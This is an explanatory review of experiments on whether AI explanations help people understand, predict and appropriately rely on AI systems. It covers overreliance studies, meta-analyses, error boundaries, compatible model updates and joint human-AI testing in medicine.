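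Taking the test didn't by itself reduce people's confidence. The supervised group's average rating rose slightly after the eight predictions and fell only when participants learned how well they had done. In most everyday uses of AI, people don't get that feedback.

### Explanations that make a system look competent

Explanations can also mislead people about what a system can do. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) studied systems that answer questions about pictures. They secretly gave the systems half of the pictures without colour, while the 160 participants saw every picture in colour. They used only questions that a system answered correctly with colour and incorrectly without it, so they knew the cause of every wrong answer.

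Half of the participants saw only the answers, and the other half also saw the systems' explanations in ordinary English. Everyone rated the systems' abilities from 1 to 5. Sieker and colleagues expected the explanations to expose the problem with colour. Instead, the explanations raised the average rating for recognising colours from about 1.7 to 2.2 when the colour was missing, and the rating for overall competence from 1.7 to 2.0.

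This is partly because of how the explanations were worded. One system, when asked about the season in a colourless picture, answered that it was fall "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". It had apparently guessed the colour from the presence of trees. To a participant looking at the colour version, the answer would seem like evidence that the system could see green.

"Illusion" is a little strong for some of these results. People still thought the systems were poor, since the answers were visibly wrong. The explanations raised the rating for recognising colour, which was clearly a mistake. They also raised the rating for recognising shapes, from about 2.2 to 2.8, but that may have been fair, because removing the colour leaves the shapes in place.

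Explanations in ordinary language may make this worse. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) describes research in which laypeople and students of AI attributed human-like mental abilities to a system because of its explanations, most strongly when these were in natural language. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding text written by a language model to visual explanations raised people's ratings of how well they understood the AI and how much they trusted it. Given the results from Chromik and Sieker, such ratings are weak evidence that people understood more.

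### Were the participants trying?

Most of these participants were members of the public who earned a few dollars for a short online session. Perhaps they did badly because they had little reason to try.

Chromik's two groups offer a rough test of whether more effort helps. The supervised participants spent an average of 28 minutes exploring, writing and predicting, twice as long as the online participants, but on average they got only 0.19 more questions right (rough 95% confidence interval −0.2 to 0.6). Their wrong answers were off by an average of 1.07 bands, compared with 1.22 for the online participants, which was a significant difference. The extra effort seems to have helped a little, but not nearly enough to make the model predictable.

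Effort may have had more effect on how people judged themselves. The supervised participants lowered their ratings significantly after trying to describe the model in writing, as people had in the original experiments. The online participants also wrote descriptions, but their ratings hardly changed until they saw their results. Chromik and colleagues think the online group relied on quick impressions and didn't notice the gaps in their understanding.

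The comparison is less certain because the groups also differed in other ways. For example, the online study required a degree, while half of the supervised group had only finished school. If education helps with this task, the comparison understates the benefit of effort.

Other studies used bonuses or attention checks to keep people attentive. In a study by He and colleagues, people were paid for each accurate prediction and still projected their own preferences, though the bonus was only 10 cents. In Xuan's study, only one of 201 people failed the attention checks, but these asked about facts printed on the same page, so they would miss someone who read without much thought. Low effort probably explains some of the overconfidence and mistakes. It is a less convincing explanation for scores that stay near chance even when people take their time, as in Chromik's supervised group and the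 study of reasoning texts by Levy and colleagues.

### What would change with longer contact?

Underdetermination is the cause most closely tied to seeing only one decision, because each new case can rule out some of the possible rules. Chromik's model used seven features with a few possible values each, so only 384 different applicants were possible. A loan officer might see most of the common ones within months. People would also be more likely to notice a fault like missing colour if they watched one system make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. Sieker's participants saw a mix of systems with and without the fault, which made a pattern hard to spot.

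Practice should also ease the load on memory, as people learn which parts of a display they can ignore.

But seeing more cases isn't enough if people interpret them badly. Six of Chromik's participants thought aloud as they worked. Some drew a general rule from a few details, for example that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed another feature that mattered. Some assumed that a feature must always push the risk in the same direction, and called the AI illogical when a case broke this pattern. People may need to make a prediction and then find out whether it was right. This kind of practice helped participants in the study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues.

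Projection may last longer. He and colleagues found no evidence that people who had used AI more projected their own preferences less or predicted GPT-4o better. But they compared different people at one time, so they couldn't see whether anyone had improved. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) tested learning more directly, using math tasks on which ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still expected it to fail on the tasks that people find hard, even after seeing many of its results.

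This assumption is often right. According to *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), how hard people find a question is a good predictor of how well language models do on it, at least for the models of that time. This makes the assumption harder to unlearn, because many of the results people see will seem to confirm it. The paper also notes that, in practice, people make poor use of difficulty when looking for a model's errors.

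The illusion of understanding could even grow with use. Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026), in *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, argue that someone who has used an AI assistant for weeks may feel they know how it thinks and stop reading its explanations. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests, relatedly, that people feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. Neither argument is backed by data from long-term users. Both are plausible, though, because Chromik's participants became less sure of themselves mainly when someone marked their answers, and using a system for longer doesn't provide that feedback.

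## Do explanations improve the decisions people make with an AI?

Someone who uses an AI at work has to decide whether to act on its output. They seldom have to predict that output, because it is already on the screen. An explanation could help with either task without helping with the other.

For example, a loan officer could correctly predict that the bank's formula will approve Carl, the applicant with eleven missed payments, then follow the formula and make a bad loan. Another officer might have no idea how the formula works but refuse Carl after phoning his previous lender. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the people who best predicted the model's output were no better at using it.

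### When more agreement helps

Suppose a loan officer makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice from an AI that is right 80 times. The bank then adds explanations, which make the officer 10 percentage points more likely to follow any piece of advice, right or wrong. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Officer follows it | Officer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice (80 cases) | 60, rising to 68 | 20, falling to 12 |
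| Wrong advice (20 cases) | 10, rising to 12 | 10, falling to 8 |

The officer decides correctly by following right advice or rejecting wrong advice, so the number of correct decisions rises from 70 to 76. The officer has not become better at telling good advice from bad, even though this increase makes the explanations seem to work. Overreliance, or following an AI's advice when it is wrong, has risen from 10 cases to 12.

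If the AI were right only 40 times out of 100, the same change would reduce the officer's correct decisions from 60 to 58. Correct decisions from following right advice would rise from 30 to 34, but those from rejecting wrong advice would fall from 30 to 24. An explanation that raises agreement equally for right and wrong advice helps only if the AI is right more than half of the time.

Even the improved score of 76 is lower than the 80 the AI would have got alone. Researchers use the term complementary performance for a result in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. For yes-or-no decisions, a simple sum shows what this requires:

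Team's correct decisions = AI's correct decisions + wrong advice rejected − right advice rejected

With explanations, this gives 80 + 8 − 12 = 76. To improve on the AI, the officer has to reject more wrong advice than right advice. This gets harder as the AI gets more accurate. If the AI is right 95 times out of 100, an officer who catches all five mistakes but also rejects five good recommendations does no better than the AI.

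### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Many early studies found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2021) pointed out that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that persuaded people to agree with the AI would have raised their scores.

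Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. In pilot studies, people without help had scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on logic questions.

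Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words found by LIME or a phrase chosen by one of the researchers. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument. Each version had about 100 participants. People judging reviews earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, a score they couldn't reach by copying the AI.

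People and the AI together did better than either alone on all three tasks, but no explanation made a significant difference to overall accuracy on any of them. On beer reviews, people working alone scored 82%, those who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw LIME's highlights scored 88%. The researcher's highlights didn't significantly improve on LIME's, so the flaws in LIME can't be the main reason explanations didn't help.

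On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on most beer reviews, so if explanations had increased agreement with right and wrong advice equally, the overall score should have risen a little. It didn't, so either the rise was too small to detect or agreement increased more for wrong advice, perhaps because people were already accepting nearly all of the right advice.

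Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes. Participants saw the right answer after each review, so they may also have learned to be suspicious.

Comparing explanations with a confidence score is a demanding test. Explanations that fail it might still help people who would otherwise see only the AI's answer. But most AI systems of this kind can easily produce a confidence score, so developers have little reason to add explanations that help no more than the score does.

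### Can the person check the answer?

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on that study, later proposed a reason for results like these. Their paper *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, and that showing how the AI reached that answer is not enough.

A maze is a case where checking is cheap. The AI says there is a way through and draws the route. Finding a route could mean exploring many dead ends, but checking one only requires following the line. If the line goes through a wall, the person knows not to rely on it and can solve the maze themselves. (A bad route doesn't prove that there is no good one, so the check works in only one direction.)

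In most studies, checking is much harder. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that praises the special effects and the theme but concludes that the film was terrible. The AI calls the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlights may show exactly which words led the AI to its answer, but the reader can't tell from them whether the answer is right. To find out, they have to read the whole review, which means doing the task themselves. If the AI predicts that a defendant will commit another crime, even reading the whole file won't show whether the prediction is right, because that depends on what the defendant does later.

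A small change to the question can make an explanation much less useful. If the question is which of three maze exits is nearest, drawing the route to the exit the AI chose doesn't show how far away the other two are.

If people could check every answer perfectly, even a poor AI would be useful. They could accept its answer when it was right and otherwise work the problem out themselves:

Team accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

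Here *a* is the AI's accuracy and *h* is the person's. Someone who is right 80% of the time would score 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% with help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. The formula holds only if the AI's successes are unrelated to which problems the person finds hard.

Fok and Weld compared 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations in five of them let people check the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24 tasks, the team did better than either alone in only three, and in those three it also did so without explanations.

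The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, when the results were already public. The successful tasks also had other things in common. Four of the five involved answering questions, and in two of those the person could interact with the AI. The theory is more convincing as an account of why highlighted words so often fail than as a proven way to make explanations work.

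Fok and Weld also object to the usual way of measuring overreliance. If an AI recommends approving two loan applicants with identical files, a loan officer might approve both, only for one to repay and the other to default. By the usual definition, the officer relied on the AI correctly in the first case and too much in the second, though nobody could have told the two applicants apart. Fok and Weld would ask whether the officer followed whichever judgment, their own or the AI's, was more likely to be right given what they knew at the time. By that standard, some of the overreliance in these experiments may have been reasonable.

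### Easy and hard decisions

Whether someone can check an answer also depends on what they already know. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and about half also saw the words that most influenced it, according to LIME.

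The researchers focused on 14 biographies that the AI got wrong. They measured how hard each one was by how much people disagreed about it when they had no AI:

Difficulty = 1 − (share choosing the most popular answer − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

The 0.2 is the share each of the five professions would get if people guessed at random. The difficulty is 0.2 if 84% of people agree on an answer and 0.6 if only 52% agree.

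People followed the AI's wrong advice much more often on the harder biographies. On the easy ones, people who saw highlighted words followed wrong advice less often than those who didn't. This benefit shrank as the biographies got harder and was gone by the hardest, where the highlights may even have increased overreliance. Zhang and colleagues think people judge the AI's reasons by comparing them with a clear answer of their own, which people who are unsure don't have.

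The evidence for this is fairly weak. The change in the effect of explanations was only just significant (*p* = 0.039). When the researchers compared each group with the answers people had given without AI, they found no significant difference between the groups at any level of difficulty. They also analysed only how people responded to wrong advice. The highlights might have made people more suspicious of correct advice too, in which case lower overreliance would not mean better decisions.

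If the pattern is real, explanations like these would suit tasks with many easy decisions, such as checking an AI that removes obviously abusive posts. They would be less useful for a difficult diagnosis, where a doctor most wants help.

### Factory workers and radiologists

Most of the experiments so far tested members of the public on unfamiliar tasks. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested people on work they did for a living and found clear benefits from the explanations.

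In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, of which 28 were defective. In the second, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, of which seven contained at least one. Everyone saw the AI's estimate, on a scale from 0 to 100, of how likely the board or the lungs were to be fine. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the places that most affected this score.

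| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty cases a person catches and the share of good cases they pass. With this measure, people can't score well by passing everything, even though 86% of the images showed nothing wrong. The improvement was significant in both experiments, and the heatmaps didn't slow people down.

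With heatmaps, the factory workers followed more correct advice and rejected more wrong advice. This fits Fok and Weld's theory well. Workers could compare each board with a picture of a faultless one, so when the heatmap highlighted a component, they could quickly see whether something was wrong with it. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with members of the public, the heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for workers. This suggests the benefit came more from the task being easy to check than from the workers' experience.

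Part of the benefit may have come from knowing where to look. A score of 40 means the board probably has a defect, while a heatmap also shows where the defect might be. Knowing the location is useful even to a worker who doesn't understand how the AI works.

The radiologists' results are more mixed. They found the same share of lesions with or without heatmaps, so they gained only by raising fewer false alarms. The reported figures imply that they correctly cleared about 77% of the healthy X-rays with heatmaps and 68% without. But with heatmaps they also rejected less of the AI's wrong advice, as Bansal's participants did on beer reviews. The drop in rejections is uncertain because the AI's scores imply that it was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays.

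The radiologists with heatmaps had slightly higher balanced accuracy than the AI alone (83.8% compared with 82.2%), but they classified fewer X-rays correctly overall (79% compared with about 90%). The AI missed two of the seven X-rays with lesions, while the radiologists missed fewer than one on average. Balanced accuracy weights each miss about six times as heavily as a false alarm, which seems reasonable when the patient may have cancer.

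The factory workers with heatmaps also did slightly better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. However, neither experiment included people working without an AI, so Senoner and colleagues could not show that people and AI together did better than either alone.

### When the explanation itself is wrong

An AI can give a wrong explanation for correct advice, or the reverse. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, tested all four combinations of right and wrong advice and explanations on 136 people, 83 of whom they classed as experts on birds. Participants identified twelve birds, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right half the time.

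Some participants saw a sentence describing the bird's features, and others saw three photographs that the AI had found similar. Half of the explanations were incorrect. An incorrect sentence might describe a cerulean warbler as having a grey head, which it doesn't have. An incorrect set of photographs showed species other than the one the AI had named.

Non-experts did worse when the explanation was wrong. With photographs, they identified 49.3% of the birds when the explanation was correct and 36.7% when it was incorrect. With sentences, the figures were 48.8% and 42.9%. Non-experts probably found it hard to tell that the advice was right when the evidence for it looked wrong.

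Correct photographs made experts more likely to follow the AI's advice when it was wrong. In these cases, a correct explanation showed three birds of the species that the AI had mistakenly named, which made the mistake look well supported. Experts rightly kept to their own answer only 29% of the time when the photographs were correct, compared with 57% when they were incorrect. Explanations written as sentences had no such effect.

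The incorrect photographs may have helped partly by revealing the correct answer. In one case, the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, but all three photographs showed Tennessee warblers. An expert who recognised the species would have had good reason to reject the advice.

These results give some reason to doubt that accuracy is what matters most in an explanation. In the study by Baer and colleagues, people predicted an AI's behavior better when its heatmaps were more accurate. But when someone is deciding whether to accept a single answer, an accurate explanation of how the AI reached a wrong answer can persuade them to accept it. The experts working with the AI still did better than either the experts or the AI alone, whether or not the explanations were correct.

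### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write explanations that are much more persuasive than a few highlighted words, which could make overreliance worse. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations that varied in persuasiveness. None meaningfully improved people's accuracy or how well their confidence matched it. People relied on the AI more, but their reliance on its wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on its right ones. Persuasive explanations also made people slower.

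Whether explanations improve people's decisions may depend on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that different decisions may need different kinds of support. Its first experiment measures the separate effects of the AI's prediction and explanation by presenting them in separate stages.

### Averaging over many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others into one estimate. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone, and how well the two performed together.

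To compare results across tasks, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by how much individual scores vary. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means the averages differ by 5 points.

On average, people with an AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

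The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for several tasks. People identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

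Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. This is good evidence against expecting explanations in general to help, but some may still help. If only a few explanations let people check the answer, they would barely affect the average. The analysis also compared different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Two years later, the same researchers had AI agents collect and analyse experiments on generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As before, people with an AI did better overall than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35), though only 54 experiments allowed the second comparison.

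This time, the gains over people alone were larger when the AI explained itself. The researchers report no such link when the comparison is with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Explanations would produce this pattern if they simply made people agree more with a capable AI, as they did for the invented loan officer. The finding is also exploratory. The researchers tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, so some links could be due to chance.

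### Do explanations need feedback to work?

In most of these experiments, people never found out whether their decisions were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis to see whether this mattered. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 decisions. Only ten papers included a version in which people learned the correct answer after each decision.

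When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI did worse together than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people had both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30), but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may have been no benefit. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

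Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback lets people learn which explanations accompany good advice. An officer who sees that the AI is often wrong when it stresses a high income can start to question those approvals. Without feedback, an explanation only makes the advice sound more reasonable. People respond to mistakes they see. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* that people bid less to use an AI tool when they had seen it fail more often. Knowing which advice to distrust is harder, because it requires learning the AI's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong.

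The positive estimate comes from only 24 results, and none of the reanalysed studies randomly assigned who got feedback. The studies with feedback may have used easier tasks or more motivated participants. If a team with both explanations and feedback does well, that also doesn't prove the explanations helped. Bansal's participants got feedback after every answer and did better than either people or the AI alone, but they did just as well when they saw only the AI's confidence.

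## How can the failures of a human-AI team be foreseen?

With feedback, people can gradually learn which of an AI's recommendations to distrust, but in a hospital or a bank the mistakes they learn from may be serious. One way to foresee such mistakes is to teach users where the AI fails, so that they can step in. Another is to have testers find out how people and the AI fail together before anyone relies on the team.

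### Why a less accurate AI can make a better team

Suppose a bank is choosing between two AIs to advise a loan officer, and tries each on the same 100 applications. (The numbers are invented.)

AI A is wrong about 10 applications, all from self-employed people. The officer knows this, decides those 10 without help and gets 80% of them right. The officer follows the AI on everything else, so the team makes 2 mistakes.

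AI B is wrong about only 6 applications, but they have nothing visible in common. The officer has no reason to question its decision on any of them, follows the AI every time and makes 6 mistakes. The team with AI B makes 94 correct decisions, compared with 98 for the team with the less accurate AI.

AI A's advantage depends on how well the officer knows its error boundary. If the officer is right 80% of the time on any application they decide alone, then:

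Team's mistakes with AI A = 10 − 8 × *r* + 0.2 × *w*

Here *r* is the share of the 10 bad recommendations that the officer overrides, and *w* is the number of good recommendations the officer overrides. An officer who spots only half of the bad ones makes 6 mistakes, the same as with AI B. An officer who spots all 10 but also overrides 20 good recommendations makes 6 mistakes too. General suspicion of an AI can therefore lead to as many mistakes as missing half of its errors.

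In *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, Bansal (2021) proved that, in a simple setting, taking the user's mental model into account when training an AI can produce a better team than using the most accurate AI available.

### Learning an error boundary by experience

Bansal's thesis also includes experiments from 2019 on how people learn such boundaries. An AI called Marvin advised participants on a long series of objects that differed in features such as size, shape and colour. For each object, they could accept Marvin's recommendation or do the task themselves. Accepting a wrong recommendation carried a large penalty, so participants had good reason to learn when Marvin failed.

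In one version, Marvin was wrong about small circles. One participant worked this out gradually. After a costly mistake, she began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its advice on small blue ones. Several mistakes later, she started overriding those too, then made another mistake on a red one. After that, she treated all small circles alike, whatever their colour. Most of her mistakes came before round 45. Most other participants also ended up playing close to the best possible strategy.

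Teams did worse when Marvin failed on several different combinations of features instead of one, and when the objects had more features. More features mean more possible explanations for each mistake. If every feature has two values, three features allow 12 rules that combine two of them, such as "small circles", and six features allow 60.

The consistency of Marvin's mistakes mattered even more. When they all fell within one region, the share of participants choosing the best action rose towards 100% with practice, even if Marvin was sometimes right in that region. When Marvin also made occasional mistakes outside the region, the share stayed close to 50% and hardly improved. Participants had no way of knowing that a stray mistake, such as one on a large square, wasn't part of a pattern.

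These conditions were favourable for learning because participants found out the result of each decision, and Marvin's main weakness could usually be described in a few words. Few real AI systems have weaknesses as easy to describe as failing on small circles.

### When an update moves the boundary

Developers regularly replace an AI with a more accurate version, which can make what users have learned about the old one out of date. Suppose the bank updates AI A. The new version is right about all the self-employed applicants but wrong about 5 people with ordinary salaries. Nobody tells the officer, who still decides the 10 self-employed cases alone and accepts the AI's decisions on everyone else. The officer makes 2 mistakes on the self-employed applicants and 5 on the others.

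| Version of AI A | AI's correct decisions | Team's correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 98 |
| Update that makes new mistakes | 95 | 93 |
| Update that only fixes old mistakes | 95 | 98 |

The last row shows an update that corrects five of the old mistakes and adds none. The officer's habits still work, and the team will improve further if the officer learns which self-employed applicants the AI now gets right.

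Bansal calls an update compatible if the new version is right in every case where the old one was right. In the experiments, compatible updates improved the team's performance, while incompatible ones made it worse even though the AI had become more accurate.

Developers can train for compatibility by adding a penalty for new errors:

Training loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × penalty for mistakes the old version did not make

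A larger *λ* preserves more of what users have learned, but may make the AI less accurate overall. Bansal tested this tradeoff with logistic regressions and small neural networks, including on data from high-stakes fields. The first gains in compatibility generally reduced accuracy only a little, and further gains reduced it more. Warning users about an update might also help, but they would still have to unlearn the old boundary and discover the new one.

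### Teaching people about planted failures

Bansal's participants learned from their own mistakes. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations could instead teach people where an AI fails. Players in a small custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II defended against waves of enemies and chose when to let an AI help.

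The researchers had deliberately made the AI perform badly in about a third of the waves. One planted rule made the AI stop attacking and walk towards the enemies if there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

After playing with the AI, participants went through recordings of its play. For each action, they could see which facts about the situation had led to it. An experimenter showed them how to use the display and had them read several explanations aloud and say what they meant. Participants then explored the rest on their own.

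After this training, participants understood the AI better and scored higher. The researchers found no significant improvement without the explanations. Participants got better at choosing when to use the AI and found ways around its weaknesses. For example, some moved their own units to draw enemies out of the bottom left so that the AI would keep fighting.

Some wrong ideas were hard to correct, however. Several players called the AI terrible and were reluctant to use it, although it performed well in most waves. Others understood an explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. Many described the AI as if it were a person, with comments such as "It is scared of the big enemies." The players had 50 to 100 hours of experience with StarCraft II, and its ordinary computer opponents, which behave more predictably, may have shaped their expectations.

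The paper charts the improvements in players' scores and in their decisions about when to use the AI, but it doesn't report how many people took part and leaves the full findings to another publication. The planted failures also followed exact rules, which gave players something definite to learn from the explanations, but real failures may not follow such rules.

Earlier in the same project, Druce and colleagues had trained an AI to play Amidar, an arcade game in which the player moves around a board and avoids enemies. The AI played about as well as a person and seemed to dodge enemies skilfully. But its score collapsed when the researchers removed enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited, which should not have made the game harder. The AI had memorised good moves for familiar situations without learning a general rule, so the researchers could find no sensible explanation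 of its choices. A user could learn that such an AI fails in unfamiliar situations, but would struggle to tell which situations were unfamiliar to it.

### Explanations in the middle of a task

Participants in the StarCraft study could examine the AI's behaviour after the fighting ended. In Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, people had to follow the explanations while they worked. An ad hoc team is one whose members have not worked together before. Here, 30 people each built a house in the game Minecraft with a robot that collected and crafted materials.

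Each person built the house with three versions of the robot. One gave no explanation, one displayed a short phrase about its current action, and one showed its decision tree with the active path highlighted. The tree had only four possible outcomes.

In a separate study, 48 people watched the game and answered questions about the robot. Both types of explanation helped them understand its decisions, but only the tree helped them predict what it would do next. If better prediction led to better teamwork, the tree should have been the most useful display in the building task.

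The 13 slower players finished sooner with the short phrase than with either the tree or no explanation. The 17 faster players took longer with explanations than without them. They were also slower when the display showed both how the robot chose its actions and how it guessed what the player was doing than when it showed only how the robot chose its actions. Yet players overall rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent than the one without explanations.

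Paleja and colleagues suggest that paying attention to the display hurt skilled players more than the information helped them. The groups were small, and the researchers divided players into novices and experts only after seeing that their times for building the house alone fell into two clusters. The robot was also designed to cooperate well, so experts may have had little to gain from understanding it better. The tree might have been worth reading if the researchers had planted a failure in the robot. Still, the study is a reason to teach people about an AI before they start work, when they have attention to spare.

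### Practice at finding mistakes

An easier form of training is to show people some of the AI's mistakes and let them practise spotting them. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice along with the words LIME highlighted, and then gave a final answer.

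Everyone judged two sets of ten reviews, and the AI was right about eight in each set. Between the sets, three of the four groups did a debugging exercise with eight other reviews. They corrected highlights that seemed wrong, said whether the AI's advice was right, and then found out how they had done. The fourth group judged eight reviews in the ordinary way.

The researchers hoped the exercise would help people judge when to rely on the AI. Instead, the average accuracy of the groups that did it fell from 67% to 63%. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 28% of the time, down from 34%. Their estimates of how often the AI was right did not improve. The fall in accuracy was statistically significant, but most of the changes in reliance were not.

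One problem with the exercise is that it made the AI look less accurate than it was. The AI's advice was right on only half of the debugging reviews, compared with 80% in the main task. The researchers did this to encourage a critical attitude and avoid revealing the AI's true accuracy. But a person who took the exercise as a fair sample would reasonably trust the AI less afterwards.

Participants also underestimated the AI. Across all groups, they thought it had been right on fewer than six reviews out of ten, when it had been right on about eight. An exercise in finding mistakes is best suited to people who rely on an AI too much, but these participants needed to rely on it more. In terms of the loan example, the exercise seems to have made them reject more good recommendations without helping them recognise the bad ones.

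The group that saw the AI's worst performance first had the clearest drop in reliance, which fits the idea that a bad first impression lasts. However, the order of the debugging reviews made no statistically significant difference overall. The study is better evidence against training people on an unrepresentative set of mistakes than against practice in general. The StarCraft players also saw many failures, but each had a cause they could learn to recognise. The AI's mistakes on hotel reviews may well have had nothing in common that a person could spot.

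### Testing the person and the AI together

Even if users can't learn where an AI fails, testers can use a method called Joint Activity Testing to find out what happens when it does. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, researchers there developed the method in 2020 to fill a gap in how organisations deploy AI in risky environments, especially medicine and defence.

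Testers choose cases on which the AI's output ranges from very good to very misleading. People work through the cases with and without the AI, and the testers measure their performance at each level of output quality. The results show how much good output helps, how much misleading output harms, and how quickly help turns into harm as the output gets worse.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a large test of this kind. 450 nursing students and about a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They did this without AI, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with notes that marked important data in the patient's vital signs, or with both the percentage and the notes.

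Performance meant how well these ratings separated emergencies from other patients. Participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, but 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

Performance can fall by more than 100%, as this invented example shows. Suppose nurses without AI rate their worry at an average of 7 for emergencies and 4 for stable patients, a gap of 3 points. If good predictions make them 60% better, the gap grows to 4.8. If misleading predictions make them 100% worse, the gap disappears, and they can no longer tell the patients apart. At 120% worse, the gap is −0.6, so they are more worried about the stable patients than about the emergencies.

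An average would hide this. If nine predictions in ten improved performance by 60% and the tenth reduced it by 110%, the average would still be a 43% improvement. A hospital that looked only at the average could buy the system without learning that it sometimes led nurses to the wrong patients.

Adding notes to the predictions made no significant difference. The notes were a kind of explanation, since they pointed to the data that mattered, but they did not protect people from a misleading percentage. Notes shown without predictions had a similar but weaker effect, helping in some cases and harming in others.

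Working alone, nurses easily handled cases that the AI struggled with, so the two should have made a good team. But nurses lost this advantage when they saw the AI's predictions, because they did not reliably recognise which ones were wrong. The researchers think the predictions changed how nurses thought about the patients. Their further analysis suggests that the nurses had not stopped making an effort or decided to leave the work to the AI.

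Most of the participants were students, and reading past records is different from caring for a patient in the room. The test shows how bad the result can be when the AI is misleading, but gives little evidence of how often that will happen. To estimate that, a hospital would need to know how the AI performs on the hospital's own patients. The method is also slower and more expensive than testing an AI alone, and designing the cases takes expertise.

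The researchers warn against simply patching each failure that a test reveals, because no test finds every weakness and a patch can introduce new ones. Bansal's results on updates suggest that a patch can also disrupt users if it shifts the error boundary they had learned. The researchers would put more effort into helping people notice unexpected failures and recover from them.

### Structuring the search for faults

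Someone has to work out why a case went wrong before they can look for others like it. After-action review is a method for doing this that the US Army developed for its training exercises. A group goes back over an exercise and discusses four questions:

1. What was supposed to happen?
2. What actually happened?
3. Why was there a difference?
4. What should we do next time?

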